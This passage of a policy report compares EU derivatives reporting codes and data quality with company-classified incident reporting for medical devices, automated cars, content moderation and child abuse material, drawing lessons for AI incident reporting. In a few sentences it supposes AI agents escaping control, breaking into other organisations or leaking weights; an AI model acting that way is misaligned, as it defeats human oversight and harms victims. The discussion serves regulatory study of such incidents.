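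Where the codes worked, they were very useful. EMIR reports contain little information about the companies that file them, but Abad and colleagues used the LEI to look up each company's industry and ultimate owner in commercial databases. They found that banks' interest rate derivatives gain value when rates rise, while those of insurers and pension funds lose value, which is the kind of fact regulators had lacked in 2008.

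The clearest measure of the problem is how often a repository can find both reports of the same trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the EU's repositories, and its *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) describes the two steps of this check. *Pairing* finds the two reports by looking for the same two company codes and the same trade code in each. *Matching* then compares the remaining details, such as the amount and the end date.

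During 2020, the share of open derivatives for which the two parties' reports could be paired rose from about 40% to 53%. Six years after reporting began, about 20 million were still unpaired, even though the parties had to agree on only three fields. Some were unpaired because the parties had disagreed about who should create the trade code. Others were unpaired because one firm reported individual trades while the other reported its combined position, or because one firm had not reported at all.

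### The codes and the common fields

The legal entity identifier (LEI), a code of 20 letters and digits, came first. The first four characters identify the organisation that issued the code, the next 14 identify the company, and the last two are check digits calculated from the other 18. The code contains no description of the company, so a company can keep it after moving or changing its name. Anyone can look up an LEI for free in a public database and find the company's legal name, its address and often its parent.

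Check digits catch typing errors. The calculation replaces each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and sets the last two digits so that the whole string, read as one number, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. In a shortened example, a company with the number 12 gets the check digits 62, because 1262 = 13 × 97 + 1. If a clerk types 2162 instead, the remainder is 28, and software can reject the code. But if the clerk enters another company's valid code, the remainder is still 1, so the check misses the error.

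A company has to renew its LEI every year by confirming its details, which usually costs less than $100. If it does not, the code *lapses*. A lapsed code still refers to the same company, but the address or parent company listed in the database may be wrong.

Many companies saw no need for an LEI until they could not trade without one. From January 2018, new EU trading rules barred investment firms from carrying out reportable trades for clients that were eligible for an LEI but did not have one. The industry called this "no LEI, no trade". So many clients were unprepared that, for six months, ESMA let firms trade for clients that had given them the documents needed to apply for an LEI. The rule gave investment firms a reason to get their clients registered, because they would lose business if clients failed to do so.

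The unique transaction identifier (UTI) links the two reports of one trade. It has up to 52 characters and begins with the LEI of whoever created it, so two firms can't produce the same code by accident. The harder problem is that both parties need to report the same code, and therefore only one firm may create it. Two international committees of central banks and securities regulators, known together as CPMI-IOSCO, published guidance in 2017 that sets an order of responsibility. In simplified form:

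1. If the trade goes through a clearing house from the start, the clearing house creates the code.
2. Otherwise the trading platform does.
3. If there was no platform, a service that confirms trades electronically may do it.
4. If there was no such service either, the two parties agree which of them will.
5. If they can't agree, they write both LEIs backwards, and the company whose reversed code comes first in order creates the UTI.

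The last step is arbitrary, but it leaves the parties nothing to dispute. They reverse the codes before sorting them because LEIs from the same issuer begin with the same characters, and without the reversal, some issuers' customers would have to create the UTI nearly every time. In the EU, the firm that creates the UTI must also send it to the other party by 10:00 UTC on the next working day, so that it arrives before the reporting deadline.

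The unique product identifier (UPI) identifies a type of contract. All ordinary swaps of a fixed rate for the six-month Euribor, a benchmark interest rate, can share one 12-character code, regardless of which banks trade them. One organisation, the Derivatives Service Bureau, issues these codes. Regulators can use them to add up the trades in a product without interpreting each firm's description of it. According to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the EU uses the UPI for derivatives that have no ISIN, the older code for securities.

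These codes do not standardise the other fields on the form. If one bank enters an interest rate as 2.5 and the other enters the same rate as 0.025, their reports will not match. In 2018 CPMI-IOSCO published guidance on *critical data elements*, which sets a definition, a format and a list of permitted values for around a hundred common fields. The US adopted many of these elements in December 2022 and added the UPI in January 2024. The EU's revised reporting rules, EMIR REFIT, took effect on 29 April 2024. They also required firms and repositories to use a single machine-readable format throughout, so that a repository can automatically reject a report with a missing or malformed field, according to ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025).

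### One swap of €100 million

Suppose two EU companies, Larch Bank and Oak Insurance, agree on a ten-year swap. Larch will pay Oak a fixed 3% a year on €100 million, and Oak will pay Larch a rate that moves with the market. The €100 million is the *notional amount*, which they use only to calculate the payments and never exchange. Each company must report the swap by the end of the next working day.

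| Field | Larch's report | Oak's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company | Larch's LEI | Oak's LEI |
| Other company | Oak's LEI | Larch's LEI |
| Trade code if each uses its own | L-77120 | OAK/0413 |
| Trade code if they share a UTI | Larch's LEI + 77120 | Larch's LEI + 77120 |
| Notional amount | €100 million | €100 million |

If each company uses its own trade code, the repository has two reports with different codes and counts two contracts worth €200 million in total. The LEIs show that Larch and Oak traded with each other, but the companies might well have agreed two identical swaps that day. With a shared UTI, the repository pairs the reports and counts one contract worth €100 million.

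A regulator can't correct for double counting by halving every total, because a trade with a company outside the EU produces only one report. Suppose there are ten swaps of €100 million each, six between two EU companies and four between an EU company and a foreign one. The repository receives (6 × 2) + 4 = 16 reports, which add up to €1.6 billion. Half of that is €800 million, but the true total is €1 billion.

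The shared code also helps regulators find mistakes. If Oak enters the wrong end date, the two reports still pair but their end dates do not match, so the regulator knows that one of them is wrong. Without the code, the reports would look like two different, plausible swaps. Abad and colleagues sometimes used the better report of a pair to correct the worse one.

If Larch and Oak later put their swap through a clearing house, two new contracts replace it, one between Larch and the clearing house and one between the clearing house and Oak. The repository may then hold four correct reports worth €400 million in total. Matching them by UTI reduces these to two contracts worth €200 million. In 2016 the reports did not record who had originally traded with whom, so Abad and colleagues left linking the two contracts to later work. The rewritten EU form has a field for the code of an earlier trade,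 which should make this easier.

### The figures before and after the rewrites

ESMA publishes several indicators of how well the two sides' reports agree. They cover slightly different things, and ESMA's method has changed, so the earliest figures are only roughly comparable with the latest.

| Share of EU derivatives reports with the problem | Before the rewrite | May or mid-2024 | December 2024 | End of 2025 |
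|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides report different numbers of trades | 26.1% (September 2021) | 33.9% | 20.5% | About 10–12% |
| The two sides report different numbers of positions | – | 55.2% | 22.2% | About 10–12% |
| No paired report | About 47% (end of 2020) | About 30% | – | About 10–12% |
| Valuation out of date | – | About 25% | 16.2% | Below 5% |
| Valuation missing | – | – | 12.6% | About 10% |
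| End date missing or abnormal | – | About 11% | Just over 10% | About 2% |

The rewrite appears to have made matters worse at first. The 26.1% in the first row was a peak, and Cappitech's *ESMA collected data* reports that the figure then fell well below 20% during 2022. The improvement from 33.9% to 20.5% in the rewrite's first eight months therefore did little more than reverse the increase caused by the changeover, and the real gain came in 2025. Someone evaluating the rewrite at the end of 2024 could have concluded that it had achieved nothing.

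Rejections followed a similar course. Repositories rejected about 1.4% of records before the rewrite, about 20% when it took effect, and between 1% and 2.5% by February 2025. Each rejection keeps a defective record out of the data, but the regulator does not have the record until the firm corrects it.

According to ESMA, the number of unpaired derivatives fell from about 20 million at the end of 2020 to about 5 million a year later. Much of this fall was probably due to Brexit rather than better reporting. British firms had accounted for roughly half of all open contracts, and Brexit removed them from the EU's data.

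Matching is harder to track than pairing. ESMA monitors it, but the derivatives charts in its report on 2025 do not include a matching rate. Comparing matching rates from before and after the rewrite would also be unfair. S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023) notes that the rewrite raises the number of fields the two sides must agree on from 53 to 149. Suppose each field agrees 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. Then 77% (0.995^53) of paired reports would match completely with 53 fields, but only 47% would with 149, even if firms were just as careful as before.

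The United States has no pairing rate because its rules require only one of the two parties to report each swap. This saves one report per trade and avoids most double counting, but the CFTC has no second report to compare with the first.

It is unclear how much of the EU's improvement is due to the new codes and fields. As firms adjusted to them, ESMA and national regulators were also pursuing the firms with the worst reporting. They asked 86 companies to fix 228 problems, and within a year the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. ESMA credits both the common format and this follow-up, but their effects are hard to separate because regulators can pursue a mismatch only after shared codes have made it visible. Fines probably mattered less, since in 2024 national regulators took two formal measures under EMIR's reporting rule, with fines totaling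 €90,000.

### What the codes did not fix

Valuations are the most important remaining weakness. Regulators need to know a contract's current value because it determines who owes whom if a bank fails. The share of open derivatives with no valuation rose above 25% during 2025 and was still about 10% at the end of the year. In its report on 2020, ESMA found hundreds of thousands of contracts with valuations dated from 2015 to 2018, and another 748 with valuation dates in the future.

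Other values were up to date but absurdly large. ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022) describes a recurrent problem with contracts that firms valued at more than €100 billion. An automatic check cannot reject every extreme value, because some are genuine. ESMA instead sent national regulators lists of suspicious values, totalling 3,493 values between August 2020 and August 2021. It sent 84 notices and received 19 replies. A single wrong value of that size can distort an analysis of the whole market, even if the LEI and UTI reported with it are accurate.

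**Lapsed LEIs** are a weakness of the identifier itself, since companies often obtain a code for one transaction and then have no reason to renew it. EU rules require the reporting company's own LEI to be current but accept a lapsed one for the other party, because a firm can't force its customers to renew and rejecting the code would mean losing the report. The regulator can still tell which company a lapsed code refers to, but may not know who owns that company now.

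Firms also apply the codes inconsistently. DTCC, which runs trade repositories, warns in its piece *ESMA's 2025 Report on the Quality and Use of Data* that differences in how firms fill in the LEI, UTI and UPI can still prevent reports from pairing. DTCC sells services to firms with this problem, but its warning fits ESMA's finding that at least a tenth of reports remained unpaired.

The repositories can introduce errors of their own. In one review, ESMA compared the data that 11 large firms had sent with what the repositories had stored. Most differences were harmless, such as rounding, but in a few cases a repository had altered a firm's data in ways that mattered. In another review, ESMA checked what four national regulators had received on one date. The repositories had left out about 389,000 derivatives that those regulators were entitled to see and included about 1.1 million that they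 were not entitled to see.

EU reporting of securities financing, such as short-term loans backed by bonds, suggests that a shared format alone does not make two firms agree on what they have traded. The rules required the modern format from the first day of reporting in July 2020, but between June 2023 and the end of 2024 the two sides' counts of open trades still differed for an average of 35% of records. That was worse than the result for derivatives in December 2024, though the comparison isn't exact because securities financing has its own complications.

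### How long it took and what it cost

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | G20 leaders agree that firms should report over-the-counter derivatives |
| 2012 | The EU adopts EMIR |
| 2013 | Reporting of swaps begins in the US |
| 2014 | Reporting begins in the EU |
| 2017 | International guidance on the UTI and the UPI |
| 2018 | International guidance on critical data elements; "no LEI, no trade" in the EU |
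| 2022 | Main part of the US rewrite takes effect |
| 2024 | The US adds the UPI; the EU rewrite takes effect |

The EU collected derivatives reports for ten years before it had a full set of common codes and fields. Waiting for international guidance explains only part of the delay, because the EU's rewrite came six years after the last major piece of guidance.

The total cost is hard to establish. The fee for an LEI is trivial for a bank, and most of the expense must come from the computer systems that produce, send and check the reports. ESMA gave firms and repositories 18 months to prepare for the 2024 rewrite. Some repositories were still late with important functions, including the data exchange that lets one repository pair its reports with another's.

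Part of the burden on firms came directly from standardising late. When the EU rewrite took effect, 12 million open contracts, about 36% of the total, were in the old format and lacked some of the new mandatory fields. Firms had 180 days to convert them, work that would have been unnecessary if the fields had existed in 2014. They did little over the summer and hurried before the deadline, and by February 2025 about 2% remained. Many of these were trades between companies in different countries, where no single regulator could easily force both sides to act.

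The repairs also left overlaps between reporting regimes. A firm may have to report the same business under EMIR and under separate rules for securities transactions. In 2025 ESMA asked the industry how to remove the duplication and whether firms could "report once" instead. It also began a cost-benefit analysis of the options, with conclusions due in 2026.

### How AI differs

Very few companies report under AI regimes. In the EU, 184,000 companies report derivatives, and ESMA counted 13.8 billion new trades, contract changes, valuations and other events in 2025. By contrast, the US Commerce Department expected its proposed rule on training runs to cover at most 15 companies, and officials could read about each of the roughly 80 incidents alleged against OpenAI. Volume alone is therefore a weaker reason to require machine-readable codes for AI than for derivatives.

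Misreporting is harder to detect when there are few reporters and few incidents. In the summer of 2020, one company that misreported its trades visibly inflated the number of open equity contracts at a whole repository. ESMA noticed because the total was so far from its usual level. With 15 reporters and a few dozen incidents, there would hardly be a usual level to compare against, and one company's reporting habits could account for most of the total every year.

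The lack of a second party matters more, because a shared incident number would not reveal an incident that nobody had reported. Both parties to a swap keep records because each wants to receive its payments. The EU requires both to report, so one party's report can reveal that the other's is missing. ESMA looked for companies that reported contracts with another company that reported none in return. It estimated that firms had failed to report between 3.2 and 3.7 million open derivatives at any one time in 2020, or 8–9% of those it could check. No similar estimate is possible for AI incidents. When an agent misbehaves inside a laboratory, the developer may hold the only record. If the agent breaks into another organisation, the victim knows that something happened, but it may not know which model was responsible and usually has no duty under AI law to report.

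The American swaps regime is closer to AI reporting in that only one party files. But the other party has its own copy of the contract and can answer the CFTC's questions. For a training run, the nearest equivalent to that other party is perhaps the company that rents out the chips, and a developer that uses its own data centre has no such company to check with.

AI also has no standard product. Derivatives vary widely, but most of the market consists of a few familiar types. Swaps made up about 88% of the outstanding interest rate derivatives that Abad and colleagues studied, and their original terms clustered at round numbers such as 5, 10 and 30 years. A form with fields for the amount, the rates and the dates therefore describes most of them well. AI models are harder to fit into a fixed set of fields because developers keep changing them, and incidents vary even more. A death, a stolen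 password and a defaced wiki have no common unit like the notional amount, so a regulator can't add them up even after removing every duplicate.

Finally, firms and regulators mostly agree that a derivative is a signed contract with a start date and a price. Even so, ESMA's report on 2020 says that reports may be missing partly because member states define derivatives differently. AI laws use vaguer terms, such as "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define.

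## What firms' own classification does to data in other sectors

Both parties to a European swap report it, so a mistake by one firm can show up as a mismatch with the other's report. AI developers will mostly classify their incidents alone. Companies already classify what they report on their own in four other systems, for US medical devices, US automated-driving crashes, content moderation in the EU and child abuse material found online. In each system, regulators or outsiders have checked some of the companies' classifications against other evidence.

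A company may choose the wrong category because the rule supports more than one answer, because sorting takes staff time, or because the right category would bring more scrutiny or expense. Ambiguous rules should scatter errors in both directions, saving time should lead to blank fields and catch-all codes, and incentives should push errors towards the categories that bring the least scrutiny or expense. These patterns are only clues, since a vague rule also gives a company with a motive to misclassify more room to do so.

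### Deaths filed as injuries or malfunctions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. As Babic, Cohen and colleagues explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), a malfunction is reportable if a recurrence would probably kill or seriously injure someone. This test for near misses is more usable than any in the AI laws because it depends on the fault rather than on how close the patient came to harm. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report and chooses the event type itself. The report goes into a public database called MAUDE.

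In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) looked for reports that describe a death but are classified as another type of event. Their software searched the text of reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient expired", and people then read samples of the results.

The search found 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths and the other 138,996 as injuries, malfunctions or "other", or had left the event type blank. The team estimated that the patient had died in about 23% of the second group, or roughly 31,552 cases. That brings the total to about 182,700 deaths, 17% of which had not been filed as deaths.

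Some of the 31,552 reports are probably classified correctly. Lalani and colleagues read the rule as requiring a manufacturer to file a death report when it does not know why a patient died. But FDA, in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, tells reporters to file a death report only if they believe that the device was, or may have been, a factor. A manufacturer that does not know the cause could decide that it has no reason to suspect its device, and file a malfunction report instead.

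Manufacturers also have a motive to avoid classifying an event as a death because, according to Lalani and colleagues, death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. The FDA says it reviews every report it receives, but Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and co-author of the study, doubts that its analysts can get through the lower-priority ones, according to MassDevice's *Study*. The study can't show how often this motive influenced classification, because a rule this loose would lead even a company with nothing to hide to make many of the same errors.

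Later work on AI devices found errors in both directions, which is more consistent with ambiguity than with concealment. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose event types for 1,841 reports without seeing the manufacturers' choices. The model's choice differed from the manufacturer's in 119 reports (6.5%). Human reviewers checked a sample, and where they preferred one answer, it was the model's 88% of the time.

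Six of the disagreements involved deaths. In one, a stroke patient who could not understand instructions vomited and died during an MRI scan. The manufacturer classified the death as an injury, although it reported that the position of the surveillance camera had made it impossible to detect her distress. The model classified it as a death, and all four reviewers agreed. In the other five cases, the manufacturer had classified the event as a death and the model assigned a less severe category. The reviewers unanimously agreed with the model in three of them. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but in these cases manufacturers overstated the device's part in a death more often than they understated it.

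### Late reports and bundled reports

Late reporting is easier to measure than misclassification, at least when the manufacturer fills in the dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
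|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group says that manufacturers missed the deadline for more than 1.2 million reports. That total apparently includes reports with unusable dates, since only about 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were demonstrably late. A blank date may be due to carelessness, but it also prevents anyone from proving that the report was late.

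Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. One of the manufacturers, Becton Dickinson, attributed its late reporting to a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020 (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025). If so, many of its late reports describe events that the FDA would otherwise never have heard about. An audit can therefore make the data more complete but the company look less punctual, and a regulator that ranked companies by lateness would penalise a company for searching its old records.

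More active enforcement could deter late reporting, according to MedTech Dive's account of the study. A few companies are responsible for much of the late reporting, so the FDA could start with some of them, much as the EU's derivatives regulators pursued the firms with the worst data. Using enforcement against misclassification is riskier, because fear of a penalty is one reason to choose a milder category. The US aviation regulator dealt with that fear by handing its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim credit this arrangement with making people more willing to report.

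Convenience is the most likely cause of the errors in *summary reports*, in which a manufacturer describes many events in one filing. The FDA's main programme for such reports hid severe injuries from the public for decades, until the agency ended it in 2019. But the agency has continued to allow summary reports through exemptions it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026).

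HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of all 6,308 summary reports filed between July 2019 and June 2025. These covered 159,503 events, 91% of which involved high-risk devices. In 694 reports, the manufacturer ticked "no" in the field for whether the report was a summary. In 423, it wrongly entered "1" as the number of events. Anyone who added up the event counts would have missed 11,902 events, or 7% of the total, even though the manufacturers had filed the reports.

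Vague entries in these reports are harder to excuse. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it selected "insufficient information" as the problem code. More than half of the reports arrived after the deadline.

Software could catch the counting errors as reports arrive. MAUDE has a field for the manufacturer's exemption number, so a computer could reject any report that lists an exemption for summaries but has "no" in the summary field. The vague problem codes would get through, because they are valid entries.

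### Categories that do not fit AI devices

Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports on AI devices that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023. Reporters had filed 91% of them as malfunctions, compared with 77% for other devices. Only two reported deaths. Both were of users of the same blood glucose monitor, and nothing in either report suggested that the monitor was responsible. Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues note that the makers of these products may have been more diligent than others, like Cedar in the earlier example of three firms.

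Babic and colleagues also criticise a report from HeartFlow, whose product analyses heart scans. The product missed a patient's heart disease, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow classified the event as an injury, although it traced the mistake to a human analyst rather than to the software. Babic and colleagues consider this classification inaccurate. But the FDA's rules, as they describe them, count user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so HeartFlow's choice is at least defensible. If five academics and a company can read the rule differently when the facts of a case are known, two companies will surely disagree when they are not.

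Some faults in AI devices have no category. Suppose a device gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overstates the risk, but no doctor can detect this from one patient, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault is visible only across many patients, and MAUDE collects individual events. The same is true of a device whose accuracy declines because hospitals start to use it on different kinds of patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report such changes every quarter, which would also work for chatbots.

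Reports on AI devices also have more gaps. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on devices in general, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43%. Manufacturers sometimes tried to get missing information and failed, as when the user of a glucose monitor refused to troubleshoot with the company.

More detailed categories would not necessarily help. MAUDE reports include a device problem code, chosen from a list of 487, in addition to the event type. The event type assigned by Li and colleagues' model differed from the manufacturer's in 6.5% of cases, but the problem code differed in at least 84%. For a group of reports on one ultrasound system, the manufacturer chose "poor quality image", while the model tended to assign "defective component". Both codes were right, because a faulty probe had caused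 the poor image. The FDA tells manufacturers to use the most detailed code that fits, but this doesn't settle whether to record the symptom or the cause. Separate fields would allow manufacturers to record both.

The 487 codes do not cover every problem. In data for April to August 2026 from openFDA, the agency's public data service, the code for "no appropriate term available" appears 15,295 times, more than the 11,850 for "computer software problem". Some manufacturers must have found no suitable code, and others probably stopped searching before they found one.

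### What device identifiers can fix

MAUDE has several of the identifiers that AI incident forms lack. A manufacturer's report number generally consists of the company's registration number, the year and a sequence number, and follow-up reports keep the same number. MAUDE also has a field for the *unique device identifier*, a code on the label that identifies the product's maker and model.

These codes make a wrong category less damaging, though they do not correct it. An analyst who searches for one pump's identifier gets every report on that pump, including any death that the manufacturer filed as a malfunction. Hospitals must also report device-related deaths to the FDA, and identifiers could help match their reports with the manufacturer's. If one report listed a death and the other a malfunction, that would be a reason to investigate. AI laws mostly do not give the regulator a second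 report to compare.

The identifier is useful only if reporters fill it in. In 2021, Redberg asked the FDA to link device identifiers to MAUDE. In October 2026, an editorial accompanying Zhou's study still called for standardised device identification, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*.

The FDA's largest change this year is to its database rather than to the reports. In March it launched AEMS, a single system to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year. Officials planned to move device reports into it by the end of May, but in October UA.News still described the agency as moving to the new system. AEMS is meant to publish reports in real time, which will expose errors sooner, but manufacturers will still choose the event type. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns companies that the FDA will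 stop supporting some of the old adverse event codes. If a type of problem disappears from the data in 2026, the first explanation to check is that its code may have been dropped.

### Two classes of automated car

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order divides driving automation into two classes. A *Level 2* system steers and controls the car's speed while a human driver supervises. An *automated driving system* (ADS), such as the one in a robotaxi, drives the car itself under the conditions it was built for.

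How a company classifies a driving system affects whether it must report a crash. Under the rule that applied until 2025, any injury or property damage made an ADS crash reportable, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), while a Level 2 crash had to be more serious. A company could therefore report fewer crashes by classifying a system as Level 2.

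NHTSA found that companies sometimes reported Level 2 driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems (ADS), and sometimes the reverse. Errors in both directions suggest confusion more than strategy, though the agency does not say which error was more common. For example, a company could misclassify a prototype robotaxi with a safety driver because the system is designed to drive alone but a person is supervising it.

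NHTSA has responded by working with the companies to correct their entries, and it now sorts Level 2 crashes by the system that the company reported as engaged at the time. For ADS crashes, its earlier charts had relied on whether the vehicle was equipped with such a system, even though the system might not have been switched on. AI regulators will face the same choice when an incident involves a product with several models, only one of which was running.

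### Several reports of one crash

Before 2025, a car's manufacturer, the developer of its driving system and the company operating it might all have had to report the same crash. NHTSA's public files give linked reports a common code in a field called "Same Incident ID". Analysts who ignore this field may count the same crash more than once.

Reports of the same crash are fairly easy to link because different companies can independently record the place, the time and the vehicle's chassis number. An escaped AI agent has no equivalent identifier, and its victim may know it only by the address of a rented server.

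NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, prevents most duplicate reports. A company no longer has to report a crash that another company has reported, unless it has different information. This saves work, but a company can hardly know whether its information differs without seeing the other report. The agency also loses a check on the data, since comparing two accounts of one crash can reveal a mistake in either.

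The amendment also changed the reporting thresholds. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) lists a new requirement to report crashes with more than $1,000 in property damage. This relaxed the rule for ADS crashes, because companies previously had to report any damage. For Level 2 systems, companies no longer have to report a crash solely because a vehicle needs towing.

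Such a change can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 200 crashes a year, and 60 of them injure nobody and cause less than $1,000 in damage. Under the new threshold, its reports fall by 30%, from 200 to 140, even though the fleet drives exactly as before. An analyst could remove equally minor crashes from the earlier years only if the earlier reports recorded the cost of the damage. A dollar threshold reduces ambiguity, but it also gives companies something new to classify, since they have to estimate whether a scraped bumper will cost $900 or $1,100 to repair.

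Redactions limit how far outsiders can check companies' classifications. Companies may claim that the software version, the written account of the crash and whether the system was operating in its intended conditions are confidential. Tesla has done this far more than Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, so the public can compare the category Waymo gives a crash with Waymo's description of it, but often can't do the same for Tesla. NHTSA receives the full text. California law exempts entire AI incident reports from public records requests.

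The looser rules seem likely to last. In a federal notice of May 2026, NHTSA describes them as streamlining the earlier requirements. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly, and companies with no crashes need not file anything. This last change saves paperwork, but the agency can no longer distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to report them.

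### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to give users a reason for removing or restricting content. Platforms must also send each reason to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The platform chooses a category for the content, such as illegal or harmful speech, and records whether the content broke the law or only the platform's own terms.

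Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' separate transparency reports. The platforms used only part of the database's structure, and a considerable fraction of the data was inconsistent. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. Trujillo and colleagues blame the form as well as the platforms, because some of its fields did not suit the decisions the platforms had to report.

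Platforms attributed nearly all of their early decisions to their own terms rather than to the law. This is partly because some content, such as a threat, can break both. Convenience is probably a bigger reason. A platform can apply one set of terms everywhere, but it would have to check the law of a particular member state before calling a post illegal. The database also had a broad category, "scope of platform service", for content that a platform does not want to host, and staff could choose it when they had no time to look for a better one. Nobody can therefore use these records to measure how much illegal content Europeans post.

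The Commission's main remedy has been a common set of categories. Since 1 July 2025, platforms have had to collect data for their transparency reports on harmonised templates, and the Commission aligned the database with them. The first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. This should stop a platform from publishing two sets of figures that no one can reconcile. Two platforms may still put the same post in different categories. Testing this would require giving both platforms the same posts to classify, as researchers did when they gave coders the same AI incidents.

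Penalties have so far done little to improve how platforms classify their moderation decisions. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue check marks, the platform's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not its classifications.

### The surge in "generative AI" reports of child abuse material

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. A company can mark a report as involving generative AI, and the number of reports with this label has risen sharply.

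| Period | Reports labelled as involving generative AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 485,000 |
| All of 2025 | More than 1 million |

*The New York Times* reported in July 2025 that Amazon alone had filed about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found the material by scanning data it collected to train AI models and matching the files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Most of the matches were therefore presumably existing pictures that someone had posted online, not AI-generated images, so the reports do not necessarily show that offenders were putting large numbers of artificial images online. Amazon said that it had deliberately set the scan to flag too much and expected many false positives.

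Amazon's practice accounts for most of the surge. Companies filed labelled reports in the first half of 2025 at about 14 times the 2024 rate. Without Amazon's, 105,000 reports remain, or 210,000 a year, which is about three times the 2024 total. If Amazon was already filing some reports of this kind in 2024, the increase among the other companies was larger.

Amazon did not obviously break any rule. "Involving generative AI" can describe an image that a model produced, a real photograph that a user uploaded to a chatbot, or a file in a training dataset. The law also encourages companies to report too much, since a large platform that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a repeat offence, while an unnecessary report has almost no consequences for it. Device makers have the opposite incentive, because the most serious category attracts the most attention from the regulator.

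Over-reporting also caused harm. NCMEC told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were useless to the police because they left out where the material came from. The problem came to light only because the figures could be broken down by company. The total alone would have supported the wrong conclusion indefinitely. Larger fines for missed reports would probably increase over-reporting. Separate boxes for images made by AI, images uploaded to an AI service and images found in training data would take little effort to add, and Amazon's staff would have known which one to tick.

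## The case for common standards and the objections to it

Shared codes helped regulators combine derivatives reports, and misclassification made reports on medical devices and moderated content harder to use. To conclude from this that AI needs common reporting standards, one has to accept five premises:

1. Pooled reports teach authorities things that single reports cannot.
2. Authorities can pool reports only if the reports share definitions and identifiers.
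3. Firms and jurisdictions will diverge if left alone.
4. Standards reduce the divergence at a bearable cost.
5. AI is settled enough to standardise now.

A premise that holds only in part may still support a smaller standard.

### What pooling adds when reporters are few

Some harms look minor when considered individually. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for assessors to apply in order when deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response.

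| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI contribute to the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does a rule exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
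| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries' help? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that could affect other systems or countries? |

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five called for escalation, two called for an alert to other countries, and three were discarded. One of the five involved xAI's chatbot Grok, whose users created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the whole series scores 4 or 5. An authority that assessed each image separately would not have escalated any of them.

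The exercise shows how pooling can work but not how reliably, because the team chose the incidents and applied its own criteria. The team's severity scale also partly failed. Under its numerical definitions, the images reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the decision to escalate apparently rested on judgement. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a cluster of Russian influence campaigns in the test, and Gomez and colleagues think even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed it.

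So few companies would have to report that an official could telephone them instead of relying on common standards. A co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, says the bill targets a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A call can also bring out details that a form has no field for.

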